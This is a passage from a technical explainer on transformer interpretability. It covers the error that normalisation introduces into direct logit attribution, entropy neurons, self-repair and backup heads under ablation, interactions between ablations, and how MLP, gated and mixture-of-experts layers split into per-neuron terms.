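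On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130. Three texts out of about 10,000 caused this. All three contained tokens, such as tabs, that the model had not seen in the extra training, and the loss on single tokens reached 5 million. A model with a final normalisation cannot fail this badly, because the normalised stream has a fixed length, which limits the size of every logit.

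Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) explain in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* why the final normalisation is the hardest to remove. Without it, once the model ranks the correct token first, training can lower the loss further just by making the final stream vector longer, so the logits keep growing. They faded out all the chosen normalisations together and used a penalty to keep the vector's length near a fixed target. Their GPT-2 XL without any normalisation had a loss of 2.65 on the unfiltered Pile. They prefer a version that removes only the normalisations inside the layers and keeps the final one. It is more stable, but it would leave the error in direct logit attribution, since the final scale causes that error.

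### How large is the error?

Baroni and colleagues used their models to test direct logit attribution. On 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from the filtered Pile, they measured each GPT-2 Small attention head's frozen-scale share of the correct token's logit and its direct effect on that logit with the scale recomputed. They then divided the average absolute gap between the two by the average absolute direct effect.

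In the original model the error was 49 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 66, and in the control model it was 58 per cent. Without LayerNorm the error was necessarily zero, because there is no scale to recompute and so the share and the direct effect are equal.

The 49 per cent is an average, so we can't infer from it how far off any particular head is, or how often a head's sign flips as in the example. It also applies to the raw logit of a single token. The rescaling term in the formula above is proportional to the logit that remains after the removal, including any part shared by all tokens. That shared part would cancel in a logit difference, so the error for logit differences in GPT-2 could be quite different.

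Heimersheim had argued that freezing the scale probably does not hide important behaviour, because a model can learn to do without the division so easily. The success with larger models supports the view that LayerNorm's division is not needed for important behaviour. But it provides little evidence about how accurate frozen-scale shares are in the original models, which did not get the extra training and do use the division.

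Baroni and colleagues also tested attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching that uses gradients to estimate the effect of every possible patch from two forward passes and one backward pass. Researchers had suspected that LayerNorm caused much of its error, because a gradient does not capture changes along the stream's own direction. Baroni and colleagues used 480 prompts in which GPT-2 Small has to work out which of two people a sentence refers to. They patched the residual stream before each layer, where the method was known to do badly. Removing LayerNorm made no clear difference. The average improvement across layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082. They conclude that other nonlinear steps are probably responsible. They tried only one task, but the result suggests that the final scale is a problem for direct logit attribution in particular, and that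 fixing it will not make every linear approximation accurate.

### Neurons that act only through the scale

Some neurons in the last MLP layer have large output vectors that barely change the logits relative to one another. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains what these neurons do. They are often called "entropy neurons", since entropy measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are.

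GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix turns a stream of 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. Stolfo and colleagues found that the matrix maps about a dozen directions of the stream to nearly zero, and that some neurons write almost entirely into those directions. Their output increases the stream's norm and therefore the scale that normalisation divides by, which shrinks all the gaps between logits. The model becomes less confident, but the ranking of the tokens hardly changes.

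Suppose the stream in the example has a third entry that the unembedding matrix ignores. If this entry is 0, the scale is 2.58 and A leads by 1.55. If a neuron writes 4 there, the scale rises to 3.46 and the lead falls to 1.15. A drops from 4.7 to 3.2 times as likely as B, even though the neuron's frozen-scale share is zero for every token.

Stolfo and colleagues set one neuron at a time to its average activation and measured the change in loss on 25,600 tokens of web text, once with the final normalisation scale recomputed and once with it frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in the last layer, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, they differed a lot, and in some cases freezing the scale removed most of the change in loss.

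The neurons seem to act as a hedge against wrong predictions. In one text, GPT-2 Small wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the strongest entropy neuron was active and reduced the loss. When the model is right, the same neuron slightly increases the loss. It is also active when a passage repeats and the next token is easy to predict. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model the same 100 tokens twice in a row and, during the second occurrence, stopped the neuron's activation from rising above its average from the first. The entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70 per cent.

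The models without LayerNorm provide an independent check. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues set three such neurons to their average activations. This changed the loss in the original model, changed it much less in the control model, and did not change it in the model without LayerNorm. That model was also more confident than the original, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86. These neurons' lack of effect may explain part of the difference, though Baroni and colleagues suspect other causes too.

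Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, LLaMA2 7B and Gemma 2B. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. It reports largely the same entropy neurons in both, so these neurons do not explain why the two differ in confidence.

### Evidence from models with RMSNorm

LLaMA2 and Gemma use RMSNorm, so confidence regulation through the scale is not unique to LayerNorm. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the rescaling term in RMSNorm models, using four Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and Llama 3.1-8B. They asked true-or-false questions about short passages, deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time, and split the change in the log-odds of "true" against "false" into the same two terms as above.

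The rescaling term was 6 to 16 per cent as large as the direct term, and the two had opposite signs in about half the cases. Among the models with at least 3 billion parameters, the rescaling term showed no clear trend with model size.

These numbers look much better than the 49 per cent for GPT-2 Small, but the two experiments differ in more than the models. Chlenski and colleagues deleted a sentence, which changes the outputs of many modules at once, while Baroni and colleagues removed one head's output from the final stream. Chlenski and colleagues also used the difference in logits between two answers, where any offset common to both cancels. We would need the head-by-head comparison on a model with RMSNorm, using logit differences, to know which of these explains the better numbers.

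There is a little more evidence that freezing the scale often leaves the main conclusion intact. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) reports an effect that was positive in Qwen2.5 and negative in Llama3.2, and freezing the final scale changed neither sign. Kanavalau and colleagues went further and removed RMSNorm altogether. They trained models of 1 to 30 million parameters on simple children's stories and gradually removed every normalisation during training. The loss was 0.8 to 1.8 per cent higher than with RMSNorm, but results from models this small are weak evidence about whether the method would work at the size of Llama or Qwen.

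### Models that normalise after adding

The models so far never normalise the stream itself. The original transformer and BERT, an influential model from 2018 that encodes text instead of generating it, use a different order, called post-norm. They add a module's output to the stream and then normalise the result:

$$x_k = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\big(x_{k-1} + F_k(x_{k-1})\big)$$

Here $F_k$ is the $k$th module, counting attention and MLP modules together. Every later normalisation rescales what the module added. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, showed that the final vector is still an exact sum. In a model with $K$ modules, an output $c$ from module $k$ appears in it as

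$$\frac{g_k \odot g_{k+1} \odot \cdots \odot g_K}{s_k\, s_{k+1} \cdots s_K} \odot c.$$

Mickus and colleagues grouped these terms into four: the input embedding, the attention outputs, the MLP outputs, and a remainder containing the biases and the means that LayerNorm subtracts. On real text, the four terms summed to BERT's output to within $10^{-7}$.

They measured each term's importance by the fraction $c \cdot r / r \cdot r$ introduced above, on 10,000 sentences from the European Parliament. The embedding was the largest term at first but supplied only 4.5 per cent of the final vector. The MLP term supplied 40 per cent or more in most layers, and the attention term never averaged above 30 per cent. The remainder supplied up to 23 per cent of the output, so leaving out the biases would be a serious mistake here.

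Part of the MLPs' advantage may come from the order of the modules. In each layer, the attention output passes through one more normalisation than the MLP output, and Mickus and colleagues note that this probably affects the attention output's size. In a model such as GPT-2, a single final scale divides every component, so their relative sizes do not depend on where they entered the stream.

Freezing the scales is also a bigger assumption in a post-norm model. BERT-base has 24 modules, and an early module's share depends on nearly as many scales. Removing that module's output changes all of them, even if we hold every later module's output fixed. Mickus and colleagues therefore warn that their terms are not independent of one another.

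Some newer models normalise both the input and the output of each module, an arrangement called Peri-LN. The stream is then a sum of normalised outputs. To split one of those outputs by head or by neuron, we have to freeze that module's output scale as well as the scale of the final normalisation.

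## Does a large contribution mean that the component matters?

A component with a large contribution often matters, but there are many exceptions. If we remove a component, later ones may write something different, so the output can fall by much less or much more than the component's contribution, or even rise.

In the one-layer example without normalisation, the head contributes 1 to token A's lead over token B, and the MLP contributes 3. Removing the head takes away its contribution and may also change the MLP's. The head's total effect is its own contribution plus any fall in the MLP's contribution. The table shows four made-up ways the MLP could respond.

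| What the MLP does without the head | MLP's share | New lead | Total effect of the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not react | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Makes up part of the loss | 3.7 | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| Makes up more than the loss | 4.5 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| Needed the head's output to do its own work | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Only in the first row does the share tell us what happens when the head is gone.

### The indirect-object circuit

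In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 Small completes sentences in which one person gives something to another. One example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, because John is the one giving. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the correct name's logit minus the other name's. Over 100,000 prompts, this difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time.

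To find the heads that act directly on the output, they used a method they call path patching. They replaced one head's output with its output on a prompt with three unrelated names, and let the change reach the logits through the residual stream and the later MLPs while the other heads kept their original outputs. (This is slightly broader than the direct effect defined earlier, because the MLPs can react.) Heads 9.6 (layer 9, head 6), 9.9 and 10.0 stood out for raising the logit difference.

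Wang and colleagues then compared the heads' outputs with the unembedding vectors of the names. The more a head attended to a name, the further its output went in the direction of that name's vector, with a correlation above 0.81. They also calculated what each head would output if it attended only to one name. For these three heads, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They called the three heads name mover heads, because they copy a name from earlier in the sentence to the output.

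Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to names but write in the opposite direction, so they lower the correct name's logit. Wang and colleagues called them negative name mover heads and speculated that they limit the loss when the model is wrong, much like the entropy neurons in the last section.

Some heads matter a great deal without acting on the logits directly (the last row of the table). The name movers have to attend to "Mary" and not "John", and four heads in layers 7 and 8 cause them to do so. These heads write into the stream at the last position, where the name movers compute their queries. When Wang and colleagues patched all four, the name movers attended more to "John". The four heads in turn depend on heads at the second "John", which detect that the name has already appeared. A head at that position has no direct effect on the prediction, so a ranking by share would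 leave it out.

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads had started to write the correct name, and the researchers called the eight with the largest direct effects "backup name mover heads". Before the ablation, four of these had already behaved much like name movers, while others did different things, such as copying both names equally.

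The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, including the backups. Without the model's other heads, it achieves 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference. But Wang and colleagues found sets of heads whose removal changed the logit difference by very different amounts in the circuit and in the full model, with a gap of up to 3.09. They could not interpret most of these sets, so the model probably has more ways of doing the task than they identified.

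### Erasure

Shares can mislead even when nobody intervenes, because a later component may delete what an earlier one wrote. In gelu-4l, a small four-layer transformer, researchers followed the output $c$ of one first-layer head by computing $(x \cdot c) / (c \cdot c)$ for the stream $x$ at each stage. The ratio is 1 if the output is still fully present and 0 if it is gone. Across 300 texts, the typical ratio rose to about 1 when the head wrote its output, stayed there through the second layer, and fell to about 0 after the third layer's attention heads, six of which together contributed −0.90 to the ratio.

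The six heads might have been writing in that direction regardless of the first head's output. To check, the researchers subtracted that output from the input that the third layer's heads use to compute their value vectors, and changed nothing else. Most of the deletion stopped, so the later heads were responding to the earlier one.

On the prompt "I went to university at Michigan", gelu-4l's logit for "State" is 1.89 higher than its logit for "University", and direct logit attribution gives the first-layer head a sizeable positive share of that difference. But the share stayed the same when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, so the head could hardly have been contributing knowledge about Michigan. The same replacement greatly changed the shares of the other heads that scored highest on such prompts. The researchers chose these prompts to be misleading, but later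 heads cancelled much of the first-layer head's output on other text too. Over about 30,000 positions, the researchers isolated the part of the later heads' output that came from the first-layer head, and its share correlated at −0.72 with that head's own share. A list of contributions would show a large positive entry and a large negative one, both correctly calculated, for a vector that was mostly gone by the third layer.

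Something similar happens in much larger models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the stream with what the next layer adds, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both vectors have the same length, the second layer removes about a fifth of what the first one added. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers and mostly limited to neighbouring layers. The other two families, GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi, did not show it.

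To test causation, Patrawala and colleagues rescaled one layer's contribution in Llama 3.1 8B before the next layer received it. As they scaled it up, the next layer wrote more strongly in the opposite direction, and the relationship was nearly linear. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often wrote in the direction of the missing vector instead, which looks like repair.

A layer reverses only some of what the previous layer added. Patrawala and colleagues looked at the directions that made up most of a layer's output and approximated the next layer as a linear map. The next layer cancelled many of these directions almost completely and strengthened others by about half. They suggest that a layer adds several possible interpretations of a token and the next layer, after gathering more context, removes the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for instance, a layer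 might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million". They did not test this explanation. They also did not measure logit shares, so we don't know how much of the cancellation would show up in direct logit attribution. Still, the cancellation is a reason to be suspicious of large shares from early layers.

### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues studied the effects of ablation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a baseball player played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer with its output on other prompts and remeasured the shares of all the later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

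They found two reasons. First, a later attention layer sometimes increased its contribution, as layer 20's did when they ablated the attention module in layer 18. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. Second, late MLPs, which normally reduce the logit of the top token, reduced it less. At the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, together they restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. The MLPs' share of the response grew with depth, and by layer 23 of 32 they accounted for nearly all of it.

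These two mechanisms can give the same ablation result. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP subtracts 0.7 in response. If we remove the head, that subtraction disappears too, and the logit falls by 0.3. Now suppose the MLP adds nothing when the head is present and adds 0.7 when it is missing. The logit again falls by 0.3. In the first case, the head's net contribution to the normal run was only 0.3, and its share of 1 exaggerated it. In the second, the head supplied the whole 1, and the ablation understates it. To tell the two cases apart, we have to compare the later components' shares before and after the ablation, as McGrath and colleagues did.

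Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also happens when a single head is removed, and on ordinary text. They ablated each head of Pythia-1B in turn on a million tokens from the Pile, and repeated the experiment on other models. Ablating many of the heads in later layers lowered the correct token's logit by less than the head's share of it. But the difference varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. One head in Pythia-410M had a large share on many tokens, but the size of its share bore no clear relation to the effect of removing it.

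Part of this repair comes from the final normalisation scale, which usually falls when the head is removed, enlarging the remaining contributions. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough. Another part comes from a small number of MLP neurons. In Llama-7B, whose layers have 11,008 neurons each, a single neuron in the last layer often made up for a tenth or more of one head's direct effect. Many of the neurons that helped most had been lowering the correct logit, and lowered it less once the head was removed. The most helpful neurons varied from token to token. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16 per cent of the tokens.

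Models don't lose components in normal use, so it isn't obvious why they can compensate for the loss. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. But DeepMind trained McGrath and colleagues' model without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary. Rushing and Nanda prefer the idea that many layers do the same kind of work, each improving on the current guess. On this view, the first head able to do a task does it and produces a signal that stops later heads from repeating it. Removing the first head also removes the signal, so later heads do the task. As evidence, they gave the backup name movers the stream that the regular name movers normally receive, and the backups began to move names. The backups also move names in some ordinary text, so "backup" describes what they do on one kind of prompt. Heads that attend to the previous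 token or continue a repeated sequence, however, don't seem to have replacements.

Self-repair may do limited harm to the search for circuits. Researchers usually need to know only which heads matter, and Rushing and Nanda argue that a few matter so much more than the rest that partial repair rarely changes which heads researchers pick. Consistent with this, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, used activation patching on all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B in the indirect-object task and found that about 900 had a negligible effect. But when repair is nearly complete, as with the name movers, ablation can make some of the most important heads look unimportant.

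### Do the effects of ablation add up?

Shares add up to the logit by construction, whereas ablation effects have no such guarantee. Let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be the losses from removing two heads separately, and $E_{12}$ the loss from removing both. The difference

$$I_{12} = E_{12} - E_1 - E_2$$

is their interaction, and the effects add up only if it is zero. If either of two heads can do the whole of a job worth 2 logits, removing one costs nothing and removing both costs 2, so the interaction is 2. If the job needs both heads, removing either one costs 2 and removing the second costs nothing more, so the interaction is −2.

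Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the effect of removing heads from the indirect-object circuit. Removing the three name movers lowered a logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each head alone.

They used this interaction to look for backups. For each of the other 141 heads in GPT-2 Small, they measured the effect of ablating it with and without the name movers, then ranked the heads by how much removing the name movers increased that effect. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model and 50 per cent for chance. The weakness of methods that use only the intact model is hard to avoid. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely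 dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head as long as the name movers are working.

To test whether any damage of similar size would have exposed the same heads, Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, matched for depth and effect size, and the score fell to 40 per cent. They also removed the name movers while keeping the original outputs of the heads they had found, so that those heads could not compensate, and the logit difference fell sharply. In eight models other than GPT-2, adding the heads their method selected made circuits more complete than adding the same number of random heads.

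*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) ablated the heads most involved in sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Removing the top six together did only 17 to 24 per cent of the total damage expected from adding up their individual effects. Removing the top ten did about 96 per cent for one kind of sycophancy, and 127 to 148 per cent for the other two. The paper attributes the low figure for six heads to compensation among them, but heads that all depend on one another, like the pair in the example that needs both members, would produce the same result.

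Even so, a simple sum can work reasonably well on average. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, asked how well one could predict a model's output after removing any set $S$ of components, using a single score $w_i$ for each:

$$f(S) \approx b + \sum_{i \notin S} w_i$$

Their method, COAR, removes many random sets of components, records the output each time, and fits the scores by linear regression. They tested it mainly on image classifiers. In ResNet-50, whose components were 22,720 convolution filters, they removed a random 5 per cent of the filters 100,000 times for each image. The output was the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class.

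On new random sets of the same size, the predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the true outputs. Scores from removing one filter at a time had a correlation of only 0.34. Squaring these correlations gives the fraction of the variation that a linear prediction can account for, about 42 per cent and 12 per cent respectively. The predictions' correlations were higher for a smaller network, ResNet-18, at 0.74 when Shah and colleagues removed a tenth of the filters and 0.68 when they removed 15 per cent. They report that the method also makes useful predictions for the language models GPT-2 and Phi-2.

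The fitted scores probably do better because removing one component from an intact model shows its effect when every possible backup is available. A COAR score is closer to the component's average effect when a random selection of others is also missing, so some of its backups will sometimes be gone. But this doesn't make the scores reliable for every set of components. A random tenth of GPT-2 Small's heads would almost never include all three name movers and all eight backups, so the scores could do well in a test on random sets and still be badly wrong about the effect of removing those eleven heads together.

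The scores were still good enough to guide changes to a model. Shah and colleagues removed eight filters from ResNet-50, which lowered its accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66 to 20 per cent without hurting its overall accuracy.

### Ablation has faults of its own

The ablation effect is not a ground truth for checking the share, because ablation puts the model in an unusual state. Shah and colleagues stress that a component set to zero is still in the network and feeds later components values that they may never have received in training. Rushing and Nanda point out that an ablation can produce combinations of activations that no text could. They had first assumed that self-repair served a purpose in the model, and then found that some of it was a side effect of how ablation changes the length of the stream.

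The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the component's output. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they used averages over prompts built from the same template but with unrelated names. Such an average keeps the information that a name should come next but removes the information about which one. Their 5 per cent therefore measures the effect of losing only the name's identity, not everything that the name movers do.

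Rushing and Nanda compared three replacements for the output of one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head's share was largest. Replacing the output with the head's output on other text reduced the normalisation scale on 91 per cent of these tokens, replacing it with the head's average output did so on 99 per cent, and replacing it with zero (zero ablation) on all of them. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the scales fixed during the experiment.

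Activation patching can give another answer. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compared patching a circuit with setting the same circuit to zero, and the effects differed clearly in all five cases it tested. It argues that the two experiments measure different things, so neither figure is a poor estimate of the other. The same is true of shares and ablation effects. A share describes what a component wrote in the actual run, while an ablation describes what the model would do in a particular altered state. For a head with a perfect backup, a large share and an ablation effect of zero can both be correct.

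### Using both on a Sudoku model

Attribution and ablation are most convincing when researchers use ablation to test a specific prediction from attribution. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) did this in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, using an eight-layer transformer they trained to solve Sudoku puzzles step by step. The model solves 97.5 per cent of new puzzles. Each move is one token that names a cell and a digit, so there are 729 possible moves.

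Direct logit attribution indicated that some heads in the middle layers each enforce the rules for one region of the grid. For example, if a 7 is already in a column, a head that covers that column lowers the logits for placing another 7 there. If so, removing the head should raise the logits of illegal moves only in its own region. Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced the outputs of three such heads with their averages and measured the change in the logits of illegal moves.

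| Region the head covers | Change in that region | Change in a similar region |
|---|---|---|
| Columns 4 to 6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Rows 7 to 9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Centre box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

All three predictions held. Two to four layers follow these heads, so later modules could have compensated, but they did not restore the lost suppression.

They also found 91 neurons in the last MLP layer that each respond when a particular cell has only one possible digit left. Each of the 81 cells has one or two of these neurons. By attribution, a neuron adds about 3.0 to the logit of each of the nine digits in its cell and almost nothing to the logits for other cells. Since it raises all nine equally, it cannot help choose the digit. The residual stream before the last MLP already ranked the right digit first in 98.8 per cent of cases. The neuron should instead make the model fill in that cell next.

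To test this, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 1,000 boards on which two cells each had only one possible digit. They took the neuron or neurons for the cell that the model was about to fill, and set their activation to the average. The correct move's logit fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit for the other cell rose by 0.7. This confirms the neurons' role, but the drop in the logit is nearly four times the 3.0 that attribution gave.

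Self-repair can't explain the gap, because no module comes after the last MLP and repair would have made the drop smaller. The gap probably exists because they calculated the 3.0 from the neuron's output vector without multiplying by its activation. They had selected neurons whose average activation was at least 3 higher when the cell had one possible digit than when it had more. At 3.0 logits per unit of activation, that is a boost of at least 9, which is much closer to the measured drop.

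## Is an MLP layer a linear combination of its neurons?

An MLP layer's output is exactly a linear combination of fixed vectors, one per neuron, plus a constant, but the weights are nonlinear functions of the residual stream. We can therefore divide an MLP's share of a logit exactly among its neurons, but we can't use those shares to predict the layer's output for a different input.

### The sum over neurons

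Multiplying a matrix by a vector is the same as multiplying each column of the matrix by one entry of the vector and adding up the results. Applied to $W_{\text{out}}$, this gives

$$m = \sum_i \alpha_i\, o_i + b, \qquad \alpha_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot n + \beta_i).$$

Here $n$ is the normalised stream, $k_i$ is neuron $i$'s vector of input weights (a row of $W_{\text{in}}$), $\alpha_i$ is its activation, and $o_i$ is its output vector (a column of $W_{\text{out}}$). The function $\sigma$ is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or GELU, a smooth version of ReLU. As before, the output bias $b$ has its own term, but the inner bias $\beta_i$ does not.

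GPT-2 Small has 12 MLP layers with 3,072 neurons each, so splitting every MLP output by neuron gives 36,864 terms. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) sorted the last layer's neurons into four groups and added the groups' outputs back together. The sum matched the layer's actual output to within 0.00006 in every entry.

In the one-layer example without normalisation, the MLP receives (3, 1) and writes (−1, 3). Suppose it has two ReLU neurons and no biases.

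| Neuron | Input weights | Input to ReLU | Activation | Output vector | Term | Share of A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | 2 | 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| Sum | | | | | (−1, 3) | 3 |

Neuron 1 raises A's logit by 2 and leaves B's alone. Neuron 2 leaves A's logit alone and lowers B's by 1.

These shares add up in logits but not in probabilities. Yu (2023), summarising *Exploring the Residual Stream of Transformers*, gives an example with three tokens whose logits are 1, 2 and 3, so that the third has a probability of 67 per cent. Adding 1, 4 and 5 to the logits raises this to 88 per cent, while adding 4, 1 and 5 raises it to 95 per cent. Both additions raise the third token's logit by 5, and each on its own would give it a probability of 72 per cent. The results differ because the first adds 4 to the token whose logit is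 2, while the second adds 4 to the token whose logit is 1.

### What happens when the input changes

Before the ReLU, a neuron's input is still a sum of contributions from earlier components. Neuron 1's input of 2 is 1 from the embedding, (1, 0), plus 1 from the attention head, (2, 1). *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) uses this sum to measure how strongly each earlier component drives a later layer's neurons. In a real model, this split requires freezing the normalisation scale.

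Because of the ReLU, the MLP's output is not a linear function of its input. Suppose another component had added (−3, 0) to the stream before the MLP. Neuron 1's input would fall by 3, from 2 to −1, but its activation would fall by only 2, because the ReLU turns negative inputs into 0. Neuron 2's input doesn't depend on the first entry of the stream, so its activation would stay at 1. The MLP's share of A's lead would fall from 3 to 1, whereas a linear layer's share would have fallen to 0.

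If we make the same change in two steps of −1.5, the first step lowers the activation by 1.5 and the second by only 0.5. An earlier component's effect on a neuron's activation therefore depends on what the other components have written.

If we remove the attention head instead, the MLP's input becomes (1, 0). The activations fall from 2 and 1 to 1 and 0, and the MLP's share again falls from 3 to 1, as in the last row of the table of made-up responses in the previous section. No neuron's input goes below zero, so the layer behaves linearly between the two inputs. A ReLU layer is linear as long as no neuron switches on or off, but GELU curves gradually, so a GELU layer may not be linear.

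### Gated neurons

In a gated MLP, each neuron has two sets of input weights. In the most common version, SwiGLU, the activation is

$$\alpha_i = \mathrm{Swish}(g_i \cdot n)\,(k_i \cdot n), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The first factor is the gate, with weights $g_i$, and the second is the linear input. Swish is close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive, close to zero when $z$ is large and negative, and slightly negative when $z$ is moderately negative. Gating changes only the formula for the activation $\alpha_i$, so the layer's output is still $\sum_i \alpha_i o_i$, plus a bias if the model has one.

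A ReLU neuron can add its output vector or do nothing. A gated neuron can also subtract it, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out. If neuron 1 in the example were gated and kept its output vector of (0, 1), it could do any of the following:

| Gate input | Linear input | Activation | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
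| 2 | 1 | 1.76 | (0, 1.76) |
| 2 | −1 | −1.76 | (0, −1.76) |
| −1 | 1 | −0.27 | (0, −0.27) |
| −1 | −1 | 0.27 | (0, 0.27) |

In the second row, the neuron lowers A's lead by as much as it raises it in the first row. Reversing the signs of both $k_i$ and $o_i$ doesn't change what the neuron does, so the sign of an output vector is arbitrary. Even if an output vector points towards "Paris", we need to know the sign of the activation to tell whether the neuron promotes "Paris".

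Negative activations matter in practice. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have most of their influence on later computation in roughly the top and bottom 3 per cent of their activations.

Gating also makes the input side less linear, because the activation is a product of two quantities that both depend on the stream. Doubling the inputs in the first row, to 4 and 2, more than quadruples the activation, from 1.76 to 7.86.

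### Mixture-of-experts layers

Many large models replace each MLP with a collection of smaller ones, called experts. A router chooses a few experts for each token and gives each a weight $p_e$. The sum over neurons gains one more factor:

$$m = \sum_e p_e \sum_i \alpha^e_i\, o^e_i$$

The weight is zero for every expert the router doesn't choose, so those experts' neurons contribute nothing. Some models also have shared experts that process every token, usually with a weight of 1. If the example's two neurons belonged to different experts with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, their shares of A's lead would be 1.5 and 0.25 instead of 2 and 1.

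We need to include the routing weight, but we can attach it to either the output vector, as *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023) does, or the activation. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measure a neuron's importance by the length of its whole term, combining routing weight, activation and output vector over many tokens. In six models, they selected the most important 6.25 per cent of neurons for each kind of text, such as code or medicine. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58 to 74 per cent of the selected neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24 per cent. Most experts held important neurons for several kinds of text, so splitting the output only by expert would hide much of this pattern.

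To count how many neurons a model needs for a task, *Beyond Benchmarks* (Ying, Lin and colleagues, 2025) multiplies neuron terms by the unembedding vectors of the answer's tokens. The published formula includes the routing weight but only one of the two factors in a gated activation, so it approximates each neuron's contribution to those tokens' logits. The paper also reports that, in the models with shared experts, the ten experts active most often on one general-knowledge test were all shared.

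The router adds another nonlinear step. A small change in the residual stream can make the router switch to a different expert, and then all of the first expert's terms disappear from the sum at once.

### Why split the layer by neuron?

Like any vector, the layer's output splits into a sum in endlessly many ways. In the example, we could use the sum of the two activations, 3, and their difference, 1, as weights:

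$$(-1, 3) = 3\cdot(-0.5,\ 1) + 1\cdot(0.5,\ 0)$$

This is just as exact, but it gives shares of 3 and 0 in A's lead instead of 2 and 1. We could do the same with any invertible mixture of the activations, as long as we adjust the vectors to match.

Neurons are preferable because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. Neuron 1's activation depends on one direction of the stream, (1, −1), passed through one ReLU. The weight of 3 in the alternative split depends on two directions and two ReLUs, and no single ReLU can replace them. For example, if the two inputs are 2 and −1, the sum of the ReLUs is 2, but the ReLU of the sum is 1.

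Without the nonlinear function, we could mix the hidden numbers, undo the mixing inside $W_{\text{out}}$, and have the same layer with different "neurons". But mixing the inputs to the nonlinear function generally produces a different layer, so researchers say that the hidden layer has a privileged basis, meaning a set of axes that the architecture singles out.

The residual stream should not have a privileged basis, because modules read from it and write to it through matrices that could absorb any rotation. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, note that individual entries of the stream nevertheless stand out in trained models. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, a training algorithm that rescales updates entry by entry.

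A privileged basis is a good reason to look at neurons first, but it doesn't guarantee that each neuron has a single function that people would recognise. The size of a neuron's activation is also partly arbitrary. With ReLU, doubling a neuron's input weights and bias doubles its activation, and halving its output vector then leaves the product of the two unchanged. We should therefore compare neurons by this product rather than by their activations alone.

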